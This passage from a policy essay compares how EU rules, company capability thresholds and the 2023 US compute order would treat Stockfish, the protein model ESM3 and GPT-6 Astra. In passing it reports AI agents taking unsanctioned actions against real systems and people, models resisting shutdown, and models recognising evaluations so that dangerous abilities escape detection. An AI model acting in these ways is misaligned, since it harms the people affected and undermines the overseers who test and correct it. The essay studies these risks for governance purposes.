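In response to concerns about research, Hopkins argues that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that academic work would remain exempt. This is persuasive for a university model that never reaches the market, but less so when a research group wants to release its model for others to use commercially.

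There is a strong case that the guidelines exclude ESM3, but this does not show that the model is safe. It mainly shows that the duties should not depend on whether a model is "general-purpose". Amending Article 51 would address this directly, because a regulator could then assess the danger of a protein model without having to treat it like a chatbot. But an amendment is also the slowest of the four remedies, and a developer could upload a model in minutes while it was still pending.

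### The claim that narrow systems do not carry these risks

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (August 2026) defend separate rules for general-purpose models in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They write that such models have brought risks that "narrow and task-specific systems do not carry". The three risks they name are substantial help towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown.

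The statement is most plausible for resistance to shutdown. To resist shutdown, a system has to model the people trying to stop it, and neither ESM3 nor Stockfish does. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by general-purpose AI agents against real systems and people, across ten evaluation runs. A protein model such as ESM3 has no way to take such actions.

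The statement is much too strong for weapons. MegaSyn proposed toxic molecules and the Evo models designed working viruses, though neither result amounted to a weapon. One of the two sources cited by Schwab and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, does not study narrow systems, so it cannot support a comparison with them. The report also classes Evo 2 as general-purpose. Under that classification, worrying biological models are all general, but only because the definition includes the specialised ones. The same claim would be false, or at least unproven, under the Commission's guidelines.

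Across the 20 jurisdictions studied, which include the EU but not the United States or China, only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Prohibitions address how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models. A dangerous model, whether narrow or general, would therefore face few binding checks before release in most of these places.

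### Company thresholds for dangerous abilities

Leading AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of a specific ability at which they promise extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of such abilities. Most of these commitments are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to write some into law.

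The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a risk can join the list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. None of these conditions requires breadth, and Sotala's crucial capabilities would satisfy most of them. The measurability condition is more questionable, because a danger may exist before anyone knows how to test for it.

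OpenAI's thresholds have two levels, High and Critical. According to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High in biology triggers security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse if people outside the company will use it. In 2025 the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in GPT-6 Astra, and it rated the model at that level. Disclosing this while still uncertain was sensible, since tests can miss an ability more easily than they can falsely indicate one.

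Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and it also addresses models that might undermine human control. The framework covers more of the abilities that Carlsmith associates with taking power than OpenAI's three categories do.

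Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on July 8. It relies heavily on regular risk reports and provides for outside review of them. It also has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. Five days earlier, METR had published an estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed.

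A threshold triggered by a forecast gives people more time to prepare than one triggered by a test result. But it is harder for outsiders to check, and a company could just as easily forecast that it would stay below the threshold.

Companies can also change where they draw the line. According to Anthropic's list of changes, the company has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and the May 2026 version revised a threshold for weapons. Revising a threshold makes sense when the evidence improves, but the companies that write the thresholds also profit from releasing the models, and no regulator has to approve most of the changes.

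These frameworks would suit ESM3 better than the EU's test does, because an evaluator could check directly whether it helps someone design a pathogen. But each company's framework governs only its own models, so none of them requires EvolutionaryScale to check.

### A lower threshold for biology

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations, one-thousandth as many, so regulators could apply the order without settling whether such models are general.

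The largest ESM3 model exceeded the US limit of 10²³ by a factor of ten. The Commission's guidelines happen to use the same figure, so the model exceeds both thresholds. To be covered in Europe, it would also have to handle language, whereas in the United States its biological data was enough. If the arithmetic above is right, the smallest version would have fallen below both thresholds.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026) compared 14 US and 4 UK policies with the risks of protein-design tools and found that nothing equivalent for biosecurity had replaced the order. Most of the remaining policies take effect later in the process, for example when somebody orders synthetic DNA. Schwab and colleagues report that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.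 Training the largest ESM3 model took about 1% of that.

A fixed number also goes out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years and 3.7 × 10²² in three, well below the old limit. Hopkins therefore advises lawmakers to keep specific numbers out of legislation and leave the details to rules that regulators can update faster.

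Biological models can also be more dangerous when used together. One might design a viral genome and another might predict how virulent the virus would be. If each took 5 × 10²² operations to train, neither developer would have had to report anything under the order.

### Three systems under the three tests

The table applies the EU's rules, the companies' thresholds and the American order to a chess engine, the largest ESM3 model and a frontier general model.

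| | EU: is it general? | Companies: does it have a dangerous ability? | US order of 2023: does it exceed the limit for its field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | No. It plays only chess and generates no language. | No. Chess is not a tracked ability. | No. It has no biological data and is far too small for the general limit. |
| ESM3, largest version | Probably not, unless generality within biology counts. | Unknown. The biological category fits, but no company framework requires its maker to test it. | Yes, by a factor of ten, until the order's revocation. |
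| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, and almost certainly with systemic risk. | Yes. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity. | Not the biological limit. It would have had to exceed the general limit of 10²⁶. |

None of the three approaches covers Stockfish, although it is superhuman at chess, and most people would agree with that. All three easily cover GPT-6 Astra. ESM3 is the only one of these three systems whose treatment depends on which approach a government chooses.

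### What each test gets wrong, and what that costs

The EU's test uses breadth as a sign of danger. It therefore misses dangerous narrow systems and catches some harmless general ones, such as a mediocre chatbot trained with slightly more than 10²³ operations. Catching the chatbot places only a small burden on its provider, which has to produce documents but not run safety evaluations. Missing a dangerous narrow system could seriously harm people outside the company.

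An advantage of using training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when regulators can still demand precautions. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), published by the European Commission's own research centre, offers an alternative based on measured abilities. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the framework as covering attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. This would measure generality better than training compute does, but it would not help with ESM3, which could not attempt most of the questions, and it would require a finished model.

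Company thresholds target the danger itself, but they catch only the dangers that someone has listed and tested for. If a company had tested GPT-6 Astra only for help with weapons, it would have missed the hacking. Tests are also becoming less reliable for general models. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Narrow systems are easier to regulate in this respect, since a protein model cannot detect whether its user is an evaluator.

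This approach requires experts to repeat the work for every important model and every listed ability. Large companies can afford this. A law that required it of every group with a biological model would also need to provide laboratories, secure facilities and rules about who may see the results. Otherwise, many groups would stop releasing their work.

Rules for a single field depend on lawmakers choosing the right field. The 2023 order singled out biological sequences, so a model like MegaSyn, which works with small toxic molecules, would not have met that description however much compute it used. The order could also have burdened harmless research, such as a large model for improving crops, though only with a reporting requirement. A stricter requirement at the same threshold, such as a licence, would have made both mistakes much more serious.

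A government could reduce the errors by using compute and data type to decide which models to examine closely, and tests of particular abilities to decide which need safeguards. The amendment to Article 51 that Qureshi and colleagues suggest would allow something like this in Europe. ESM3 would then be evaluated without anyone having to call it general, and its provider could show that the stricter duties were unnecessary. But someone would still have to find models like the smallest ESM3, which take little compute to train and which anyone can copy.
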